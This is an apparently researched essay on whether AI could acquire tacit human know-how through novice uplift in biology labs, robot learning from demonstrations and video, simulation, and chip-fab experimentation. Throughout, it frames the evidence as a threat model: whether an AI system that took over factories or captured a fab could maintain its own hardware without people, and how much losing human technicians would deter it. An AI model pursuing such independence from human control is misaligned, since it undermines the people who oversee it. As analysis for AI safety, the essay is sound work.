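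The trial found signs of a moderate benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

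A METR article by one of the people who ran the trial calls for similar trials about every six months, because AI companies release models much faster than researchers can run such studies. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. No trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so nobody knows how much novices would gain from a model like Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its assessment of Astra's biological capabilities.

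### Why answering is easier than doing

A test question gives the model a lot of help. An expert has noticed that something went wrong, left out most of the irrelevant details and described the problem in the correct technical terms. In the virology test, the expert has also listed the possible answers. A novice at a lab bench may not realize that anything is wrong until days later, and may then describe the wrong symptom, so a model that could have explained exactly how to fix the fault may never be told about it.

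Pictures might help with this, but about 40% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded one. People who exchanged more text with the models in an average session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need more practice at getting good answers out of AI than the four hours of training they received.

Novices also have trouble recognizing a bad answer. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong materials and produced incorrect sequences. An expert might have caught these mistakes. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Assembling DNA was also one of the hardest core tasks, so an advantage in growing cells did little to help people finish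 all three core tasks.

Newer models would probably help more with this part, because the mistakes were in the models' answers. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology systems already make significantly fewer errors when analyzing sequences. It is less clear that better answers would help someone who has unsteady hands or can't tell whether cells look healthy.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may be better than text at conveying techniques such as keeping a sample sterile. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

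However, experts had overestimated how hard it would be to grow cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the group without AI managed it using the internet and repeated practice. So some laboratory skills that people usually pass on in person can be learned without a mentor. An AI system that took over might be able to train replacements for some skilled workers even if it was a mediocre teacher, as long as it could wait for them to practice.

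The trial probably underestimates what directed labor could achieve. Its participants decided when to ask for help and what to mention, whereas an AI directing a worker with a head-mounted camera could watch continuously and interrupt when it saw a mistake. A worker could also repeat one job for years, while these novices had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. In other respects, the trial was easier than real work, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. Nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish.

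### What the tests leave out

Comparable tests of equipment repair, electrical work and manufacturing seem to be rare. No large published trial appears to have measured whether AI can guide untrained people through repairing a chip-making machine or restoring a power line. Fears about weapons led companies to pay for the biology tests. These jobs don't raise the same fears, but they matter more for whether AI could maintain its own hardware.

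Good results in biology may not carry over to other fields, such as chipmaking. OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matched or beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on every test in a set of biology and chemistry tests except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI notes that it hadn't specifically trained the model on virology. If specialized training in biology doesn't improve a model's virology, it probably won't teach the model much about etching silicon. Biologists also publish many of their methods, while chip companies guard theirs. Electricians and mechanics discuss their work openly online, so models may have learned considerably more about repairing a generator than about running a chip factory.

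The tests cover relational knowledge better than Collins's other two kinds of tacit knowledge. Experts could put it into words when asked to write questions, and models now match or beat individual experts on most of those questions. If much of the know-how in a fab is also relational, the main obstacle to learning it may be getting access to what the engineers know.

The evidence on somatic knowledge is much thinner. Some of the virology questions include pictures, so they test a little of the skill needed to recognize a problem by sight. But someone else has already taken the picture and decided that it matters. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people had to use their own eyes and hands, and mid-2025 models gave them at most modest help.

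These tests barely measure collective knowledge, such as the shared judgement that engineers in a fab rely on, because experts decided the right answers in advance.

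## How robots learn manual skills from people

Someone who has read every instruction for fitting a seal may still press too hard the first time. A robot can learn some of this skill without anyone putting it into words. In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a job and train a neural network to reproduce their movements. They can then let the robot practice.

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no comparable stock of good public data. Companies therefore have to collect their own, and the cheapest recordings tend to leave out the most information.

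### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, for example by moving a matching arm or by wearing a headset and holding controllers. A computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the person's commands. These recordings are well suited to training the robot because its own body made every movement.

Recordings of people operating robots remotely contain very little about touch, since the operator can rarely feel what the robot is holding. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of the resulting limits. Operators have no good standard way to feel forces at the robot's wrist, and they can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the robots are precise to about one to three centimeters. That is precise enough to fold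 towels but not to push a small connector into its socket.

Teleoperation is also slow. To collect data for a Google model called RT-2, workers spent 17 months guiding 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations, or about 10,000 per robot (Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026). The work can be extremely repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

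The equipment is getting cheaper. A robot-data company listed by the startup investor Y Combinator put the price of a teleoperated robot at $40,000 or more. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls assembled for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing, which was roughly a tenth of what a similar setup had cost around 2020. As hardware prices fall, the operator's time will probably make up more of the cost, and Potter believes only a fraction of the data is useful.

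### Handheld devices

Engineers can record demonstrations without a robot by giving a person a handheld version of its gripper. The best-known of these devices, UMI grippers, have two fingers, a handle and a camera. The person uses one to do a job in a kitchen or workshop, while the device records the view, the gripper's path and how far its fingers open. A robot arm trained on these recordings is fitted with the same gripper and camera, so its camera captures much the same view.

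The person can feel weight and resistance through the handle, so the movements are probably more natural than in teleoperation. But a basic device doesn't record those forces. It doesn't record joint positions either, because there is no robot arm. Software has to work out later how a particular arm could follow the same path, and some paths may be too fast for the arm or out of its reach.

A simple device costs a few hundred dollars, but public collections of this data are still small. *OpenWAM* (2026) trained on data that included about 490 hours from handheld devices and nearly 3,000 hours from a single collection of robot recordings. Companies have more data; *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world movement data.

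### First-person video

The cheapest method is to put a camera on someone's head and let them work normally. Software then estimates the positions of the person's hands from the video and converts their movements into ones a robot hand could make.

Converting video of human hands into robot movements is imperfect. A pipe can hide a finger from the camera, and a robot may be unable to roll a screw the way a thumb does. Video also doesn't record force, so a hand tightening a bolt looks almost the same whether the bolt is snug or about to break.

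EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports an industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan (roughly $15) to shoot and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, a million hours would cost around $100 million, which is expensive for a university laboratory but not for a large AI company.

A robot can learn simple tasks from very little video. According to UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, the university's HumanEgo system averaged a 92.5% success rate on four tasks after learning from 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each. With 15 minutes, it reached 75%. It also did 41% better than a system that learned from the same amount of teleoperation.

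### Turning recordings into movements

Most of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to be called one. Google built it by taking a model already trained on text and images from the internet and training it further on the teleoperation data.

As Lee explains, the model received an instruction and a camera image and output a short string of numbers specifying where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times per task. In one test, the instruction was to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and the robot moved the can toward her photograph. The robot data contained nothing about her, so the model had combined general knowledge from the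 internet with movements learned from demonstrations.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training objective for such models. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the weights θ that maximize the average over all demonstrations of

log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, including the camera images and the positions of its joints, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the short run of movements that the demonstrator made next. π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the network gives to those movements. If it is low, training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way.

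Using probabilities also helps when people do a task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learned only the average movement would hit the cup.

Black and colleagues' model, π0.5, splits the problem in two. It first writes a short subtask, s, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses movements to carry it out:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

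The movements depend on the subtask and what the robot observes, but not directly on the overall instruction. The model can therefore learn how to move from other robots, and what to do next from labeled recordings and web data. Human supervisors also talked robots through household chores one command at a time, the reverse of an AI directing human workers.

### Why small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a network on situations that occurred in the demonstrations. Skilled people rarely knock things over, so the recordings seldom show how to recover. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and its hand stops a centimeter too far to the left. The camera view is then slightly different from those in the training data, which makes the next movement less reliable. That movement may take the hand farther off course, and the errors can add up until the robot is in a position that no demonstrator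 was ever in.

A simple model shows how important recovery is. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of going off course at each step. If it always recovered by the next step, it would spend an average of one step off course in a 100-step task. If it never recovered, it would average about 11 steps off course in a 50-step task and 37, more than three times as many, in a 100-step task. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the average is at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, a bound that grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

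Many tasks also fail if a single step fails. If a task has 100 steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the robot completes the task only about 37% of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.99% per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time:

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A robot that gets 99% of steps right could reach 99.99% without becoming 100 times more precise, if it noticed every failed step and tried once more with the same chance of success. This only works when the step can be repeated, as when the robot drops a sock, and not when it strips a screw thread or cracks a wafer.

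High reliability can also take a long time to achieve. In the debate with Cotra, Lee recalled that ten years earlier, Waymo's self-driving software was handling about 99% of cases correctly. People hoped to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, but this proved very hard to predict.

### Corrections and practice

The usual remedy is to record the robot's mistakes as well. *从HIL-UMI看物理AI的规模化难题，启元机器人如何布局真实世界学习？* (肖, 2026), a Chinese article on robot training, describes a technique called HG-DAgger. The robot attempts the task, a person takes control when it goes wrong, and engineers add the correction to the training data. The network is then trained on examples of how to recover from the mistakes it tends to make.

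This requires robots and supervisors in every kind of place the robots will work. The same article describes a cheaper method, HIL-UMI, which gathers corrective data with handheld grippers instead of a running robot. Its developers report success rates close to 100% after repeated rounds of training.

With reinforcement learning, a robot can also discover movements that no demonstrator used. But it needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded, and it may break things while it learns. It can do some of this practice in simulation.

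In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, the American company that made π0.5, introduced a later model, π*0.6, which learned from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own practice. A second network estimated how close each attempt was to success, and training favored the actions that improved this estimate. The company reported that this method more than doubled tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

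A robot may also be able to correct itself with less human help. *Learning from Failure* (2026) trained one model to choose movements, another to predict their consequences and a third to judge the results. The system used these predictions and judgements to construct corrections from the robot's own attempts, and reached an average success rate of 85.3%. This ability would matter especially in a world without people, where nobody could take the controls. But the system had already learned from human videos and trained on the specific tasks.

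### Tests in unfamiliar places

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene the company arranged to avoid difficulties. Tests in places the robots have never seen are more informative.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and other items in a drawer. Most tasks took two to five minutes, and the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes. The scores gave partial credit, though, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. The team ran ten trials of each task, which is too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 100 attempts. Even a robot that succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials could plausibly have a failure rate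 as high as 14%.

The training data for π0.5 included only about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household chores, in about 100 homes. One operator could record that much in ten working weeks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. Training without the data from other robots made π0.5 significantly worse at chores. Training without the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but made π0.5 worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of objects.

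The model also generally performed better when its training data came from more locations. Black and colleagues trained versions of it on data from between 3 and 104 locations, while keeping the number of distinct examples the same. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the test rooms as one that had trained in those rooms. A robot that had practiced in enough power stations might therefore learn to work in an unfamiliar one without training there.

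Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) say in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that vision-language-action models generalize well to new concepts, such as unfamiliar objects, but struggle with physical motions they haven't seen. A robot that has learned to pick up cups may manage an unfamiliar cup but be unable to unscrew a jar. The researchers propose a world-action model instead, which learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do.

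Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, learned some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. With more training, it folded an origami fox. These results show that it could learn delicate tasks from human demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that it could make movements nobody had demonstrated.

Skills can also transfer between robots with different bodies. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). It had used the industrial arms for other tasks, but its training included no demonstrations of folding on them. So companies may not need to teach every skill again for each new kind of robot, which would make codified skills much cheaper to spread.

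But The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reported in August 2026 that robots struggled with many simple tasks, including chopping vegetables and untangling cables. Difficulty with cables would matter in data centers, which contain many of them.

### Does more video make better robots?

Several projects have tested whether robots keep improving as they train on more first-person video. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it. Each time the hours doubled, the error in predicting people's hand movements fell by about the same amount. This pattern fit the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), and the models with lower errors also did better on real robots. But EconoTimes notes that EgoScale's training also included matched demonstrations by people and robots, and further robot training, so the video didn't produce these results alone.

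*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolated the effect of human video more carefully by increasing it in four equal increments, from none to 7,831 hours, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps the same. Success rates on four dexterous tasks, with 20 trials per task, rose with each increase.

The largest experiment comes from the American company Dyna Robotics, which says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, equivalent to about 170 years of waking life. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports its results on 14 tasks after some additional training on robot data:

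| Hours of human video | Overall score on 14 tasks | Success at turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The overall score rose by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. If that trend continued, reaching 97% would take about ten billion hours of video, which is a year of full-time recording by five million people. Dyna's next goal is ten million hours, so video alone seems unlikely to make robots reliable enough soon.

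Any such extrapolation is doubtful because the robot failed completely at turning a key with 100,000 hours of video but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. Other skills might appear just as suddenly, and a forecaster watching only success rates would get little warning. More training on robots could also raise the scores faster than more video would.

Robots sometimes learn better from human video than from robot recordings. When *Learning from Failure* replaced its human videos with the same amount of teleoperation data, the average success rate fell from 85.3% to 61.3%. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites HumanScale, which also found that human data could outperform the same number of hours of robot data. A likely explanation is that people with cameras visit more places and handle more kinds of objects than teleoperated robots do.

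However, the video may be useful only in combination with robot data. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that adding human video nearly doubled a model's performance in situations that appeared only in the videos, but only if the model had first trained on sufficiently varied robot data.

### Rodney Brooks on touch

All of these methods record much more about what people see than about what they feel. Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that this would stop humanoid robots from becoming dexterous, despite the billions of dollars going into training them.

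Brooks points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language by starting from signals that were already partly processed. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech-recognition systems used similar processing. Writing had long let people store language and send it elsewhere. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch, so people can't record the feeling of a loose screw and play it back to someone else, as they can with a song.

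The sense of touch is also complicated. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

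The experiment shows that touch helps a great deal, but the participant did light the match. She could still see it and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot with poor touch might likewise be slow and clumsy but still able to do the task. Slow work could be acceptable for an AI system with many robots, although fumbling does more damage when the object is fragile.

Brooks also thinks that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn to choose an immediate action based on what their sensors currently detect, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Models that output a subtask before an action, like π0.5, plan to some extent, but they don't learn how touch should change the plan.

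Brooks predicted that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity would not be profitable for more than ten years. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoids.

Collier mentioned one reply, that other sensors could make up for poor touch. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built a wristband that might help with the recordings. It uses ultrasound to track muscles, tendons and ligaments under the skin, which could reveal finger movements that a camera can't see (Ngowi, 2026, *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data*). But it doesn't directly measure how hard a finger presses on an object, and the researchers say it could eventually help robots, not that it has been shown to improve their dexterity.

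Engineers can also redesign objects to suit robots. Lee suggested bigger knobs. A better example, from Brooks's own essay, is soft packages, which have evolved together with suction cups because suction cups grip them more easily than other robot hands do. A company that designed a new factory around robots could avoid many difficult movements. But an AI system that took over existing factories would have to work with knobs, cables and bolts designed for human hands, at least until it could replace them.

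The most direct reply is to record touch. Another MIT group attached a robot hand to a glove so that it moves in parallel with the wearer's hand. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer can feel forces from its joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, but still a long way from recording everything a person feels. Touch data is also much scarcer than video because ordinary cameras don't record touch.

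The lockbox result is probably the best evidence against Brooks so far. Turning a key takes some control of force, and DYNA-2, which had trained on a million hours of video, succeeded 90% of the time. The result doesn't disprove Brooks's claim that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity, because DYNA-2 had also trained on robot data before this test. But it suggests that a robot can learn much of a skill from video if it then gets a little experience of its own. It doesn't show that the same approach would work for delicate tasks such as lighting a match.

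### From household chores to industrial repairs

Most of these tests involve household chores, but industrial firms are starting to use the same models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah that scoops material and loads it into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Another company, Almond, spent four days improving a model until its two-armed robot could remove rough edges from spacers, parts used to build the robot itself.

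These examples are closer to the work that self-sufficient AI would need, but the announcement gives no success rates. Both jobs also repeat the same few movements, which makes it faster to improve the models. The companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next, and a robot that removes rough edges all day can go through these steps quickly.

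A repair technician might see a particular fault once a year. There may be no recording of the repair and little chance to practice it. The technician also has to work out what is wrong, reach a part behind other parts, and judge whether a bolt is stuck or about to snap. Some mistakes would damage the machine further, so a robot couldn't simply try again.

Language models could help with the diagnosis, since they already answer many troubleshooting questions well. A model could suggest the next subtask for a robot to carry out, much as π0.5 does for itself. Many repairs consist mostly of common movements such as unscrewing a panel, unplugging a cable and lifting out a part. A robot that had mastered a few dozen of these might be able to do a repair that nobody had demonstrated.

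Whether this works depends on how much data each new task requires. Dong Hao, who led the HIL-UMI research, has suggested that robots might need less data for each new task as they learn more tasks. If so, robots could eventually learn even rare repairs from little data. This is still mainly a hope, although the π0.7 folding result gives it some support.

Published tests of robots repairing unfamiliar industrial machines seem to be rare, so it is hard to say when robots will be able to do this work. They will probably first learn common maintenance tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as cleaning, carrying parts and opening panels. Technicians would keep their advantage longest in rare, delicate repairs done by feel, and a factory could stop because no one was available to do one of these repairs, even if robots did everything else.

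## Whether AI could relearn know-how by simulation and experiment

Technicians who do rare repairs by feel learned to do them by practicing. An AI system that lost those technicians could try to learn the same way, either in simulation or on real machines. If it succeeded, losing the technicians would only have delayed it, and the strength of the deterrent would depend on the length of the delay.

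### Robots that practice in simulation

Engineers begin by building a virtual copy of a robot and its surroundings, with estimates of each part's weight, the motors' strength and the floor's grip. They then use reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the virtual robot, for example by rewarding it for covering ground without falling. Thousands of copies can practice at once, and nothing breaks when they fall over.

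The estimates are never exactly right, and a network trained on only one set of them may come to rely on the errors. It might learn a gait that needs slightly more grip than any real floor provides. Engineers therefore randomize the physics, giving each virtual robot different friction, weights, motor delays and sensor errors. Training looks for the network weights θ that maximize

average over ξ of R(θ, ξ)

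Here ξ is one randomly chosen set of physical properties, and R is the total reward the robot earns with those properties. If the real world's properties fall within the range of the random choices, the network should handle the real world as one more variation. Engineers can then copy the trained network, called a policy, onto a real robot.

In 2019, OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The neural network controlling the hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The skill transferred to the real hand, but on the hardest scrambles the hand finished only about one time in five.

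Walking transfers better from simulation to real robots because a walking robot consists mainly of stiff parts that move according to well-known equations, and it touches the ground at only a few points. Small errors also do little harm, because a robot whose foot slips a centimeter can correct itself with the next step.

Pushing a plug into a tight socket leaves much less room for error. If the gap around the plug is a tenth of a millimeter, a simulation error slightly larger than that can determine whether the plug slides in or jams. The result depends on friction and slight bending, which simulators usually approximate to save computing time. Soft objects are also difficult to simulate. A cable, for example, can bend in countless ways, and its stiffness may vary along its length.

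Randomizing the simulation's physics more widely helps only up to a point. A push that seats a stiff plug may bend a soft one, so the robot needs a good sense of touch to tell which kind it is holding. Robots would therefore probably need a lot of practice with a data center's real cables and plugs, even after long training in simulation.

### Why nobody can yet simulate a chip factory's yield

Chipmaking is even harder to simulate because engineers don't fully know what the simulation would need to include. An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States explains why in an essay.

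A chip goes through hundreds or thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Defects can come from contamination, variation in the materials, a machine that has drifted from its settings, or several of these at once. Sometimes the fab's sensors don't detect the cause. Other defects appear only at volume, so a pattern that comes out perfectly on test wafers may fail when the fab is running 1,000 wafers a day. A simulation can't predict a type of defect that its builders have never seen.

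Fabs therefore have to run real wafers, work out what failed, change something and try again. A wafer can take months to get through the factory. According to the Samsung engineer, fabs making the most advanced chips have historically needed one to two years of this trial and error to reach good yields.

If one production run takes three months, at most four fit into a year when each has to build on the last. Suppose that people also need two weeks to analyze each run. They would complete about 3.4 cycles a year, and an AI system that analyzed the results instantly would complete four. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the same principle, known as Amdahl's law, to research in general. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster, the job takes

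1 − f + f/s

of its original time. In Blekhman's example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. In the fab example, analysis takes up a seventh of each cycle, and no amount of intelligence applied to the analysis alone can save more than that.

The fab could also run experiments in parallel. It might process 100 batches with different settings and keep the best one, or start a new batch every week. But a batch can use only the lessons of batches that finished before it started, so a year still has room for only four rounds in which one result informs the next. This limit matters most when steps interact. A process with 350 steps has 61,075 possible pairs of steps, and engineers can't test every combination of settings, so they need early results to decide what to test next.

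Three months is too long an estimate for many problems, though. Engineers can often test a single step by processing a wafer and examining it under an electron microscope. They need the whole production run only for faults that arise from many steps together or that don't show up until the chips are finished.

### Engineers against algorithms

A game created at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, gives some idea of what an engineer's experience is worth in tuning one such step (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). Players competed to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole with plasma, an electrically charged gas. They chose settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, and a simulator showed them the resulting hole. Testing a recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, roughly the price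 of a real test, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting the target.

Six professional engineers played, and the best met the target for $105,000. Engineers with more than seven years of experience spent about half as much as those with less than one year to make the same progress.

The engineers competed against three algorithms that used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The method balances testing recipes that look promising against testing ones that would improve the model. The algorithms started with no information about plasma, and only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The team let one of the unsuccessful attempts continue, and it eventually met the target at a cost of $739,000.

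The engineers improved quickly at first but struggled with the final adjustments, where the algorithms did well. So Kanarik and colleagues let the best engineer start, then gave the engineer's results and a narrower range of settings to an algorithm. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and the best-timed handover. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little guidance, and a later one wasted money on the engineer's experiments.

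These algorithms are a poor guide to what AI could do now, because they had no information except the results of their own experiments. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about plasma and might choose better first experiments. Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms with built-in knowledge of the field could take over from engineers earlier. No one seems to have published a repeat of the contest between engineers and AI using a current language model.

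Even the 2023 results weaken the deterrent for a system that captures a working fab. The machines would still contain the settings that worked the day before, so the system wouldn't have to start with random recipes. Much of its job would be to correct for drift, which resembles the late stage of the game, where algorithms already did better than people. Kanarik and colleagues also expect that algorithms might have the advantage when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine. The engineers' early advantage would matter more if they had erased the settings before they left, or if the AI system were trying to make a new kind of chip.

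The game covered only one of hundreds of steps, and success in it doesn't guarantee success on real wafers. The abstract of *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a 2024 talk by Kanarik's co-author Richard Gottscho, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive".

Lam Research's *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) announced that the company was building the study's lessons into its own development. Other groups have trained neural networks to predict the results of etching directly. *EPreNet* presents one such network. It mentions an earlier one with an average error of just under 15% on a single measure, and notes that most models cover only a few key quantities. Such predictions could help an AI system rule out bad recipes, but it would still have to test the remaining ones on wafers.

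### How well AI chooses experiments

If each experiment takes months, a system that needs fewer of them has a large advantage. The best evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits on computing time, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem.

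Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to get an equally good result. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

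If the same advantage applied in a fab, an AI system would learn as much from four production runs a year as the experts would from about nine. The advantage may well be smaller there, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored precisely and quickly, typically in less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant.

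The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In a fab, where wafers vary for many reasons, an AI system with this habit could spend three months pursuing a false lead.

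None of the 540 model solutions the researchers classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. But neither did any of the experts' solutions, and a system trying to recover existing know-how might not need to invent much.

AI has done much worse at choosing experiments in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, giving them the records available at the time and asking what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

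In one case, a compound that killed cells also set off a strong chemical signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers told Astra to put first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, its score rose from 20% to 75%. Similar one-sentence hints corrected Astra's main decision in all five cases where the researchers tried them.

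So Astra had the necessary facts but failed to use them, much like Polanyi's medical students with their lists of symptoms. Reilly and colleagues work for a company that offers to produce training data for this skill, so they have an interest in showing that AI lacks it. They also graded the agents against what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice. Still, the contrast with *TasteVal* suggests that AI systems choose experiments best in fields where they have had plenty of quick feedback, and feedback comes even more slowly in chipmaking than in most biology.

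### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, machines run it and measure the result, and the algorithm uses that result to choose the next one. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a self-driving laboratory that grew thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The laboratory adjusted the temperature, the power and the flow of two gases. The researchers extracted a rule from the results, and a person who followed it without any algorithm nearly matched the laboratory's best film after 58 runs.

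Here the know-how came from a machine's experiments, and a person learned it afterwards. An AI system directing human workers could pass on its discoveries in the same way. But growing this film involved four settings and one layer, so it is much closer to Kanarik and colleagues' game than to making a complete chip.

Most experiments are harder to automate. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said that automated laboratories were mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry and could be extremely expensive.

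Scientists have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, Hall reports, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so the sample may overrepresent frequent AI users. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the team hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

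A growing backlog supports Lee's view that experiments determine the pace of progress. The backlog would matter less if AI could tell which experiments were unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. They compared the models with a simple guess that the next score will equal the last one. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between that guess's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. A system that could predict wafer tests this well would need to run far fewer of them, but it would probably need many real results from fabs to learn how.

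Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this need for real results is a basic limit on what AI can learn inside a data center. AI systems get good at what they can practice, and for most skills the records they would need don't exist. Learning a thousand times more from each example wouldn't help a system that had no examples. The system couldn't simulate the missing examples either, because it couldn't tell whether its simulation was right.

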